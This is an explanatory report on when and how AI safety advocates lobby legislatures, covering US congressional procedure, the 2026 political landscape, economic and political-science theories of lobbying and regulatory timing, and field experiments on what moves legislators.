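# Lobbying legislators on advanced AI before capabilities jump

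## How legislatures handle AI, and why timing matters to safety advocates

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. They do much of their work around legislatures, especially the US Congress and state legislatures, where they brief members and staff, organise voters, supply bill text and spend money on elections. They want laws in force before the systems they fear exist, whereas most lobbies ask for laws about things legislators can already see, such as a tariff or a polluted river. Some officials and company heads think these fears are overblown, and others share them but doubt that anyone can write sensible rules for systems nobody has built yet.

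Legislatures tend to act slowly even when a problem is already visible. Colorado's governor signed an act in May 2024 against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by software in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), legislators tried to narrow the act in 2025 and ended up postponing its main compliance dates to mid-2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes how they had rewritten the act and reduced its scope by July 2026, more than two years after it was signed.

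AI can change a good deal in that time. A capability jump is an improvement in the best AI systems that is fast and large enough to change what the law has to deal with. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer, on 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed. The projects included product designs, architectural plans and animations, and the median one had taken the professional 11.5 hours. The agents received the same brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows the best rate rising to 4.17% and then 15.8%. In November 2026 it reached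 41.3%, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The company's previous model in the same line had scored 17.9%.

Some of that rise comes from better testing conditions. For the 15.8% result, the testers let models operate ordinary design software and added a second agent to criticise each draft. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, also works to reduce severe AI risks, so it has an interest in the subject, though its first published result was very low. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI can do a designer's whole job. Even with these caveats, the best score grew more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, a little over half of a two-year Congress. Testimony from autumn 2025 about what agents could not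 do was out of date before the same members finished their term.

Advocates argue for starting early because AI can advance faster than legislatures can respond. Suppose a law takes two years from first draft to first enforcement, and the capability jump that makes it necessary takes one. If legislators start drafting when the jump begins, enforcement will begin a year after the jump ends, or two years after if they wait to see its results. The work therefore has to start while the best systems still look unimpressive, which is also when it is hardest to get anyone's attention.

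The case against early rules is also about timing. A law written before a technology has settled may aim at the wrong thing, and Colorado's retreat lends that worry some support. Existing laws also already apply to AI. Booth points out in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* that US statutes mostly apply regardless of which technology a firm uses. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to explain a refusal, which in Booth's reading effectively rules out decision systems based on deep learning. Such laws show that AI is already regulated, but they do less to address safety advocates' concerns, since a duty to explain loan refusals does nothing about a system that its operators cannot shut down.

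### How a bill moves through Congress

Only a member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill, so an advocate first needs a sponsor. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the steps after that. Nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber's Office of Legislative Counsel usually help turn the proposal into statutory language, and the sponsor looks for co-sponsors. The bill then goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, so the chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the few that get formal attention and may hold hearings on them. The decisive step is the markup, where the committee votes on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win the vote, so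 a willing chair helps an advocate more than a long list of co-sponsors does.

Even then the bill may never get floor time. In the House, the majority's leaders largely decide what comes up, and a simple majority can pass it. The Senate has no general rule that lets a simple majority end debate, so opponents can filibuster a bill to keep it from reaching a final vote. To stop them, supporters must file a cloture motion with sixteen signatures, wait two days of session, win 60 of 100 votes, and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. They often need 60 votes at an earlier stage too, just to take the bill up.

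Both chambers must agree to the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the voting members in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually accommodates the president's position beforehand. Any bill unfinished when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsor has to start again.

Few AI bills become law. In about February 2026, Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* reported that 145 AI bills had been introduced in the current Congress and one had passed. A selective list that the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated in August also shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. It became law in May 2025, before the first Remote Labor Index scores appeared.

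Members of Congress attach other measures to must-pass bills, which Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defence bill. Senate rules make this easier because, in most circumstances, an amendment need not concern the bill's subject. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* names the defence bill and the government's spending bills as the most likely vehicles for AI measures that could not pass on their own. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying this with limits on the export of AI chips, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding such limits to the defence bill. This route appeals to advocates because it is fast, but a few leaders negotiate the final text and can drop a provision as easily as they added it.

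Committees can also act without a bill or the president's consent. A chair can call hearings, request documents and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over records. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review article. The request did not need a floor vote, but no statute requires the companies to comply.

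### London and the state capitals

In the UK Parliament, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable. Bills that ministers support nearly always pass, and very few pass against their opposition. The House of Lords can amend a bill and, in most cases, delay it by about a year, but in practice no one can veto a bill once Parliament has passed it. Advocates therefore need to persuade ministers and their civil servants, and they lobby other members mainly to put pressure on the government.

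US state legislatures are faster and more productive than Congress. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 144 enacted. Stanford HAI counts 150 enacted, compared with 25 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025. But most state sessions end by July, so a proposal that isn't taken up in the spring usually has to wait a year.

Most of these laws have little to do with the advocates' main concern. Brennen found that companion chatbots were the most active topic of 2026. The exceptions are California and New York, which in 2025 enacted laws requiring frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Illinois legislators have since passed a bill that would add yearly outside audits.

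### Who is in the office

A member of the House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, some in Washington and some in the district. A chief of staff runs the office and a legislative director oversees policy. Legislative assistants each cover several subjects, and an advocate on AI usually meets with one of them. Junior staff answer letters and calls, while caseworkers help constituents deal with federal agencies. Senators have larger offices, and committees have their own specialist staff.

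The share of this workforce that deals with policy is small. According to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, legislative staff make up about 21% of the capacity of House members' offices, and interns and other temporary staff about 19%. In an office of twenty, that leaves about four people to cover all of federal policy. They also have less support than they once would have had. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staff are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that the expert agencies that serve Congress have lost 45% of their capacity since the mid-1970s. The obvious way to keep the law current with a fast-moving technology is to pass a short, general statute and leave the details to an agency. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision made that approach less secure by reducing the deference that courts give to federal agencies.

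These figures don't measure hours spent on AI, but they suggest why outside information is influential. The Brennan Center warns that much of this information is one-sided and comes from sources with ties to major political donors. Safety advocates and AI companies both benefit from legislatures' reliance on it. A few offices have brought in their own experts. Booth, a computer scientist, advised the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee through a fellowship. Other offices use AI itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found staff using chatbots to sort constituent mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, so a chatbot may well process a voter's letter about AI before a person reads it.

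### Channels

Direct lobbying means making a case to legislators or their staff in person or in writing, usually in a short briefing at the legislator's office. Grassroots lobbying means getting members of the public to contact their own legislators, on the theory that legislators pay more attention to people who can vote them out. US tax law uses both terms more narrowly, for communications that take a position on specific legislation, so a charity's general briefing on AI risk may not count as lobbying. In both direct and grassroots lobbying, experienced advocates make a specific request, called an "ask", such as signing a statement, sponsoring a bill or voting a certain way.

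A coalition letter is signed by many organisations or experts and shows a legislator's office that support reaches beyond one group. Expert testimony is evidence that a witness gives to a committee by invitation. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37% in the current one, while academia's fell from 26% to 15% and government's also fell. The share from a mixed category that includes civil society groups and nonprofits grew from 26% to 38%, so advocates have gained ground as well as companies.

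Help with drafting means supplying bill text or amendments. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) cites a Politico report that House drafting lawyers now receive so much poor AI-written text that repairing it can take longer than starting afresh. An outside group with a competent lawyer can save them time by supplying sound text, which also lets the group choose the initial wording. Election spending aims to influence who holds the seat. Much of it runs through super PACs, US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

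### The parties

Safety groups do not all want the same law. Nat Purser's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. A new group named Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to stop, partly to give a slow Congress time to legislate well. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) covers both groups and the AI companies, whose chief executives warn in public of catastrophe. Yet the accord that six of them signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and it remains unclear how much outside control they would accept. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, says that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, and cites the chipmaker Nvidia as an example. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have generally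 preferred light national rules to differing state ones.

The White House takes a similar line. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and regards it as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. In 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national framework that would preempt much state law, meaning it would cancel or bar state laws on the same matter. It had already set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But Brennen notes that the administration has also restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national-security grounds.

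### Power at the end of 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. By 4 December they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still open (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Both are in Louisiana, which votes again on 12 December, and Republicans are the favourites, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Democrats will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them. The new Congress convenes in January 2027. The party's plans for its first hundred days prioritise living costs and oversight of the administration (The Korea Times, 2026, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*), so AI bills will have to compete for floor time.

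These majorities fall short of what a contested AI law would need. According to Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Democrats need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and, on the latest count, thirty in the House. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, reports that Democrats disagree about whether to change the filibuster, and changing it would not affect the votes needed to override a veto. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, because so few of them are near the centre. If Binder is right, a bill that could end a filibuster might also have enough Senate votes to override a veto, though it would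 be far from what Democrats first wanted.

On its own, the majority can investigate, refuse to confirm nominees and use its control of spending. Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms* (2026), expects oversight to bring the most immediate change. Democrats will chair every committee, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The party has not settled on a bill either. The proposals surveyed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) range from compulsory audits to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

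Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. Purser told AP that the next Congress has "real dealmaking potential", citing a more engaged public and pressure from state laws. National Law Review considers measures on children's online safety and chip export controls, which already have support in both parties, the most likely to pass. Neither would directly require developers to show that they can keep control of their own systems.

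## What theories of lobbying predict about influence and timing

An advocate who wants the new Congress to go beyond children's online safety and chip exports must decide whom to approach and when to start. Political scientists and economists have theories about both, most of which predate modern AI and grew out of work on farm bills, trade policy, oil spills and nuclear power. AI lobbying resembles those cases because a small group knows more about the subject than the legislator does, and the legislator has good reason to doubt what the group says. The theories disagree on whether lobbying is mainly a way of changing minds.

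### Lobbying as information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the simplest case, in which an informed sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it. Their interests differ, and the receiver knows this and allows for it. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The sender reveals more when the two sides want similar things.

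Suppose the danger from an AI system lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The legislator wants a response exactly as strict as the danger, and the advocate always wants it 0.1 stricter. The legislator can then learn from the advocate's words, at most, whether the danger is above or below 0.3. On hearing "low", the legislator picks 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and on hearing "high", picks 0.65. An advocate who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so gains nothing by misreporting. If the advocate used a finer scale, they would have a reason to exaggerate, and the legislator would stop believing them. If the advocate wants a response stricter by 0.25 or more, the legislator learns nothing from the advocate's words.

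So a legislator may heavily discount even an honest advocate. In the example, "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so the advocate cannot convey with words alone whether a problem is serious or catastrophic. A group without money can still look for a messenger whose preferences are closer to the legislator's, such as a business owner in the district who usually dislikes regulation.

*Lobbying and asymmetric information* (Potters and van Winden, 1992) shows that when interests partly conflict, lobbying can inform a policymaker only if the message costs the group something and the group's preferences "carry information in the 'right direction'". Roughly, the group must have more to gain from persuading the policymaker when its claim is true. If it would pay whether or not the claim is true, paying reveals nothing. The policymaker therefore learns more from who is willing to pay than from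 what the message says. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, found a further equilibrium in the model, in which lobbying is only partly informative.

The sacrifice can take forms other than spending money. An engineer who gives up a well-paid job to testify has sacrificed a lot, whereas a company with billions at stake would hire lobbyists whether or not its claims were true. But the same reasoning also raises a problem for safety advocates. Someone who sincerely believes that human survival is at stake might make large sacrifices even on weak evidence, so the sacrifice is good evidence of conviction but much weaker evidence that the person is right.

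The other way to make a claim credible is for the politician to check it. In *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen 1993), a lobbyist knows whether voters favour a change and wants it regardless. A politician who checks will discover a lie, but the lobbyist loses only the effort spent lobbying. If lobbyists never lied, politicians would never check, and lying would then benefit lobbyists. In equilibrium, therefore, lobbyists sometimes lie and politicians sometimes check.

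Let α be the politician's initial probability that voters prefer the status quo, c the cost of checking and L the loss from a wrong decision. When voters prefer the status quo, the lobbyist bluffs with probability (1 − α)c / [α(L − c)]. With α at 0.8 and L at 1, a checking cost of 0.2 gives a bluffing rate of about 6%. Doubling the cost to 0.4 raises the rate to about 17%. If c is more than half of L, the politician no longer acts on an unchecked claim, and this equilibrium disappears. The politician also checks more often when the lobbyist's prize is large compared with the cost of lobbying.

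In Rasmusen's model the lobbyist has information about voters, but the same logic applies to claims about technology, and it suggests why safety advocates have a hard time. A House office with so few policy staff can't easily verify a claim that future systems may escape their operators' control. An advocate with little money would do well to make the claim easier to check, for instance by providing a company's own published test results or the number of an independent academic whom the staff can call. Rasmusen also allows that a message with no content, such as a noisy protest, may work by prompting a politician to investigate.

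In a 1992 model by David Austen-Smith and John Wright, as Rasmusen describes it, two rival lobbyists can gather information about voters. The legislator can see whether they have done so and can check their claims, and a lobbyist caught lying is penalized. The legislator makes better decisions on average, but still makes occasional mistakes. Sloof (1997), in *Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote*, corrected the analysis but upheld its main conclusion that often only one of two competing groups lobbies a given legislator, typically the one that starts at a disadvantage. On an AI safety bill that would fail without lobbying, safety advocates would be the disadvantaged group, so industry's silence would be a poor guide to how hard it will fight once the bill advances.

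### Lobbying as help for allies

Studies going back to the 1960s found that lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly persuasion, they should spend most of their time on undecided legislators. Vote-buying doesn't explain the pattern either. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites an estimate that farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill, which would make votes implausibly cheap.

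Their explanation is that legislators support more causes than they have time to work on. A lobbyist gives an allied office policy analysis, political intelligence (such as who is wavering and what the chair will accept) and labour. This help lets the office get more done without changing the legislator's views.

How much a lobbyist's help increases an office's work on AI depends on the form of the help. Suppose a lobbyist saves an office ten hours by writing a speech that the member was going to give anyway. Under the model's assumptions, the office spreads the saved time over its causes in the usual proportions, so an office that devotes a tenth of its effort to AI puts one of those hours back into AI, and one that devotes four tenths puts back four. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, in which the lobbyist's help is useful only if the office also puts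 in work. For example, a legislative assistant has to drop something else to take up a lobbyist's offer to develop an amendment.

From this, Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially the most effective ones, such as committee leaders. They also predict that legislators will welcome like-minded groups that offer useful research but no money or votes. That is encouraging for a small safety organisation with a good lawyer, but a trade association on the other side can offer research too, and can afford more lawyers. Hall and Deardorff conclude that subsidies tilt legislators' effort towards interests that can pay for them, even when no individual legislator does anything improper.

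They accept that lobbyists can persuade a legislator who has only a weak preference when a public vote is likely and its outcome is in doubt. Few AI bills reach that point. They think public pressure works on more legislators, because letters and calls from voters may make an ally work harder, make a firm opponent less active and sway someone in the middle.

These ideas are hard to apply to advanced AI because they presuppose allies. On a new subject many members have no settled view, and Hall and Deardorff regard uncommitted members as poor recipients of help because the lobbyist can't tell what they will do with it. Someone therefore has to persuade the first sponsor. Later models combine persuading legislators with helping them. Ellis and Groll (2018) let both the policymaker and the lobby gather information and pay for the work of making policy, and find that the division of these tasks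 depends on whose resources are short and what the policymaker already believes. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, point out that a legislator with little formal power can be very valuable if people who can block a bill listen to that legislator. A plausible reading is that a poor group should use cheap, checkable information to find a few allies, then put most of its labour into helping them. Briefing every office looks like a weaker plan under either theory, unless a close vote is coming.

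### When policy can change

The lobbying models mostly describe a single decision. Some distinguish stages, such as Austen-Smith's *Information and Influence* (1992), in which a group can lobby both when a committee decides what to propose and when members vote. But lobbying models explain little about why Congress takes up a subject one year and ignores it for the next ten.

Lobbying usually does not change policy. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington between 1999 and 2002. After four years, policy had not changed on roughly six in ten of them. When it did change, the change was often substantial. The better-funded side had only a weak advantage, partly because rich and poor groups often worked together and partly because existing policy already reflected earlier contests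 over the same issues. Advocates of new AI rules therefore start with poor odds, while companies that oppose new rules win if nothing changes. The same inertia would make an AI law, good or bad, hard to change once it had passed.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a small circle of officials and interested groups can control a subject for decades while outsiders accept its favourable picture of the matter. If that picture changes, other committees, courts and state governments get involved, attention attracts more attention, and policy can shift abruptly. In their best-known case, American nuclear power had friendly overseers in the 1950s but lost that protection in the 1970s. Press coverage had turned against the industry before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident reinforced a change already under way. Advocates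 without money therefore have a reason to try several venues, since a new committee or a state government may listen when the usual committee won't.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) deals more directly with timing. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government in the late 1970s and described policymaking as three streams that run largely separately. In one, officials come to see some conditions as problems. In another, specialists work on proposals, often for years and without a specific problem in mind. In the third, political conditions change with elections and public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that law can change. Kingdon stressed the long preparation needed before a window opens. Specialists and legislators need time to get used to an idea, so someone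 who starts drafting after the window opens will probably miss it.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the events that open some of these windows, which he calls focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Congress, for example, had failed for some fourteen years to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law, but passed one the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. An event's effect also depends on whether people are prepared to respond to it. Birkland found that earthquakes tended to produce more sustained policy debate than hurricanes because seismologists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety and had proposals ready.

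AI safety advocates hope for something similar from a warning shot, an AI incident or disclosure that alarms people but leaves time to act. The comparison with Birkland's cases is imperfect. Oil on a beach is visible and its cause is obvious, but an AI system that behaves badly in a test may have hurt nobody, and experts can dispute what the test means. Three Mile Island may be a closer comparison, because the damage to public health was also disputed there.

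### Whether to act early or wait

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can easily change the course of a technology but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply a similar dilemma to AI, where they think it is sharper because capabilities advance within months. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, so the case for early regulation needs premises beyond the dilemma itself.

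One consideration is that some of the harm will be irreversible. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can move, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors already using it cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. People learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the model, a planner should adopt the technology in a given sector only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it.

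In the numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk falls from 20% to about 8%. With the starting values, the new technology must be 25% more productive than the old one before even the safest sector should switch. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology allows growth of 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it allows 3.8%.

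In the model, a better technology can spread more slowly because faster growth also makes the damage grow faster, while a few years' delay sacrifices little when the benefits will be enormous anyway. This result requires large damages. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth speeds up adoption. The example is also sensitive to discounting, since growth of 3.8% nearly cancels the model's 4% discount rate, so losses decades away count almost in full.

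Acemoglu and Lensman add that firms will adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax can slow adoption, but it can't stop the wrong sectors from going first. They suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen. This gives some support for regulating how firms use AI early on, but the model doesn't cover a developer losing control of a system while still building it, which is closer to what many safety advocates fear.

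The premise about learning is the most contested. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people discover harms only through use, so that waiting only postpones the discovery. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. Without any learning, a planner should adopt it only if the chance of harm, μ, is below 25%. If full use for one period reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can then withdraw it, adoption is worth 1 − 4μ now, plus the discounted value of continuing if it is harmless. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value is 0.9(1 − μ), and adoption is worthwhile up to a risk of about 39%.

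Irreversibility weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it. Gans finds that a planner inclined to adopt should then hold back somewhat, while one inclined against adopting may want a limited trial to learn from it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly argues for small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

How well this answers the safety advocates depends on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and attributes much of the worry about catastrophe to a different kind of system, artificial general intelligence. Real use of a new social media algorithm probably reveals things that no laboratory could. But learning by doing is little help with an irreversible failure, unless smaller failures of the same kind come first. Neither model can settle whether they will, because that is a factual question about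 AI.

The case for acting early also rests on a political premise. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, accepts that most learning comes from use but observes that an industry gains political strength as it grows, so by the time legislators know what rule they want, they may no longer be able to pass it. Callander cites cryptocurrency firms, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections. One proposed remedy is to give an agency clear authority over AI before anyone knows the right rules. The filibuster and similar hurdles would then make it hard for industry to take that authority away. Callander acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency instead.

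The case for waiting assumes that a badly aimed rule is harmful and hard to correct. Colorado's legislators did correct theirs, but Congress would probably find it harder if Baumgartner and colleagues are right about inertia. Another worry, on Callander's account, is that established firms may lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach and shut out newer ones, which might be safer. Those who prefer to wait can also cite Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, which finds that tools applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, often do better than advance restrictions. Liability works less well when a disaster is too large for the responsible company to pay for.

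These premises apply to different kinds of law. Uncertainty about the right target is a strong objection to detailed technical limits, but a weaker one to laws that require companies to report incidents or that fund government experts, because such laws are useful under many different futures and produce some of the missing knowledge. Winter and Bullock argue for building this sort of capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI. People who think the danger is imaginary will still consider the money wasted.

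### A timing illustration

The following numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose a bill takes 12 months to pass and another 18 to implement. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would face that 18-month delay. Suppose also that a capability jump arrives at a constant rate with a median of 24 months, so there is an even chance that it happens within two years. The probability that the jump has not happened after *t* months is 2^(−t/24). The law needs 30 months, so the probability that it takes effect before the jump is 2^(−30/24), or about 42%.

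If advocates had started a year earlier and the jump had still not come, 18 months of work would remain, and the chance of finishing before the jump would be about 59%. If they waited another year to start, the chance would be about 30%. Powers that take effect on enactment avoid the 18 months of implementation and give a chance of about 71%, which is better than starting a year earlier. However, those powers may go unused for a while if the agency that holds them has no staff.

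The assumed median makes a large difference:

| Median time to the jump | Start now | Started a year earlier | Start now, powers take effect on enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 12 months | 18% | 35% | 50% |
| 24 months | 42% | 59% | 71% |
| 48 months | 65% | 77% | 84% |
| 96 months | 81% | 88% | 92% |

A head start helps most, adding nearly 19 percentage points, when the median time to the jump is about 16 months. If the jump is very close, the law will probably be late anyway, and if it is eight years off, there is time to wait and learn. So two people who agree about everything in the previous section may disagree about urgency only because they expect the jump at different times.

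The calculation also assumes that the bill will pass. If the bill has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the 42% becomes about 4%, and starting a year earlier adds less than two percentage points. Doubling the chance of passage adds about four. Kingdon's work suggests that this chance stays low for long periods and rises when a policy window opens. On that view, starting early is useful mainly because a sound text and a few committed sponsors are then ready when the window opens, which could also shorten the 12 months. The calculation also assumes a single jump, but a smaller first jump might open the window.

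None of these theories predicts the size of lobbying's effect. Hall and Deardorff predict that help makes an ally work harder, but that would be true whether a briefing gained an hour of a legislative assistant's time or a month. Sobel and Crawford's result depends on how far apart the two sides' preferences are, which no one can observe directly. Even Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 issues shows only which side got its way, not what would have happened without lobbying.

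## Field experiments on what moves legislators

A randomised trial can estimate what would have happened without lobbying. Researchers randomly choose which legislators an advocate contacts, then compare them with the legislators who weren't contacted. Political scientists have run such trials for nearly two decades, usually by joining a campaign that was already planning to lobby. Most of the trials concern small state bills on subjects such as bullying or veterans' benefits, but one of the largest was about AI.

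### Emails about AI

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral information and a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each type had one version about economic and technological competition and another about ethics. All invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

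Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control messages, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to favour either. Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical version did as well as the economic one in both parties.

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, registered for the webinar or attended it. The percentages are relative, so a 34% increase could mean a rise from 3% of offices to about 4%, or from 30% to about 40%. A click takes a second, may come from an aide and doesn't commit the legislator to anything.

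Offices engaged more in states that had not yet legislated on AI and in better-resourced legislatures. The first pattern gives some support to approaching legislators early, but the researchers could not assign either trait at random, so other differences between states may explain both patterns. The trial also predates ChatGPT by a year. AI has since become a common subject in state legislatures, so an email offering a basic introduction is probably less novel now. None of the messages dealt with losing control of AI.

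### Getting a meeting

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether congressional offices are more likely to grant a meeting when they are told the visitors are donors. In summer 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action sought support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of all 191 House members of one party who had not already cosponsored the bill, asking each office to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived in the district. All the prospective visitors had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them donors, while the emails to the other 127 called them constituents.

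| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on the chance of getting a meeting, but it made the member or chief of staff more likely to attend. One of them did so at eight of the 64 offices whose emails used the word, compared with three of the 127 whose emails did not. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The emails did not say which campaigns the visitors had supported, so offices may have hoped for a first donation or taken the word as a sign that the group was serious.

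Better access did not visibly produce support, though there were too few cosponsors to rule out an effect. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the trial, the same share of each group, and some of them had never answered the request for a meeting.

Donors may not have this advantage in other dealings with government. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors fared better (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But the law requires officials to answer such requests, while a chief of staff can decline a meeting for any reason.

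A group without donors can still offer legislators contact with constituents. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes two laboratory studies in which congressional staff drew up mock schedules for their bosses. Staff clearly favoured requests from constituents, but not requests from people linked to a political action committee, which gives money to candidates. *Getting a High Heel in the Door* reports a trial with state legislators in which the men were twice as likely to answer a women's group's request for a meeting if it signalled that the group was mobilising constituents.

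### Briefings, and colleagues who pass them on

Adam Zelizer ran the most encouraging trial for anyone who gives briefings. In 2015 Zelizer was an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus, an informal group of members with a shared interest, in a southern state legislature. Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 veterans' bills, picked four at random for each of about 75 legislators, and discussed those four with each legislator for around 15 minutes. One bill concerned students training as military officers, whose extra courses used up a state scholarship before they graduated. The bill sounded popular but cost money, and it failed.

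Zelizer told Grossmann, who hosts a political science podcast for the Niskanen Center, that it took about 20 such conversations to gain one cosponsor for a bill. That effect of 5 percentage points is large for this legislature, where nearly 10% of members cosponsor the average veterans' bill (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). Zelizer (2018) reports in *Legislating while Learning* that the briefings worked best on bills that a legislator's ideology already favoured. They seem to have removed doubts more than they changed minds, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying as help for allies.

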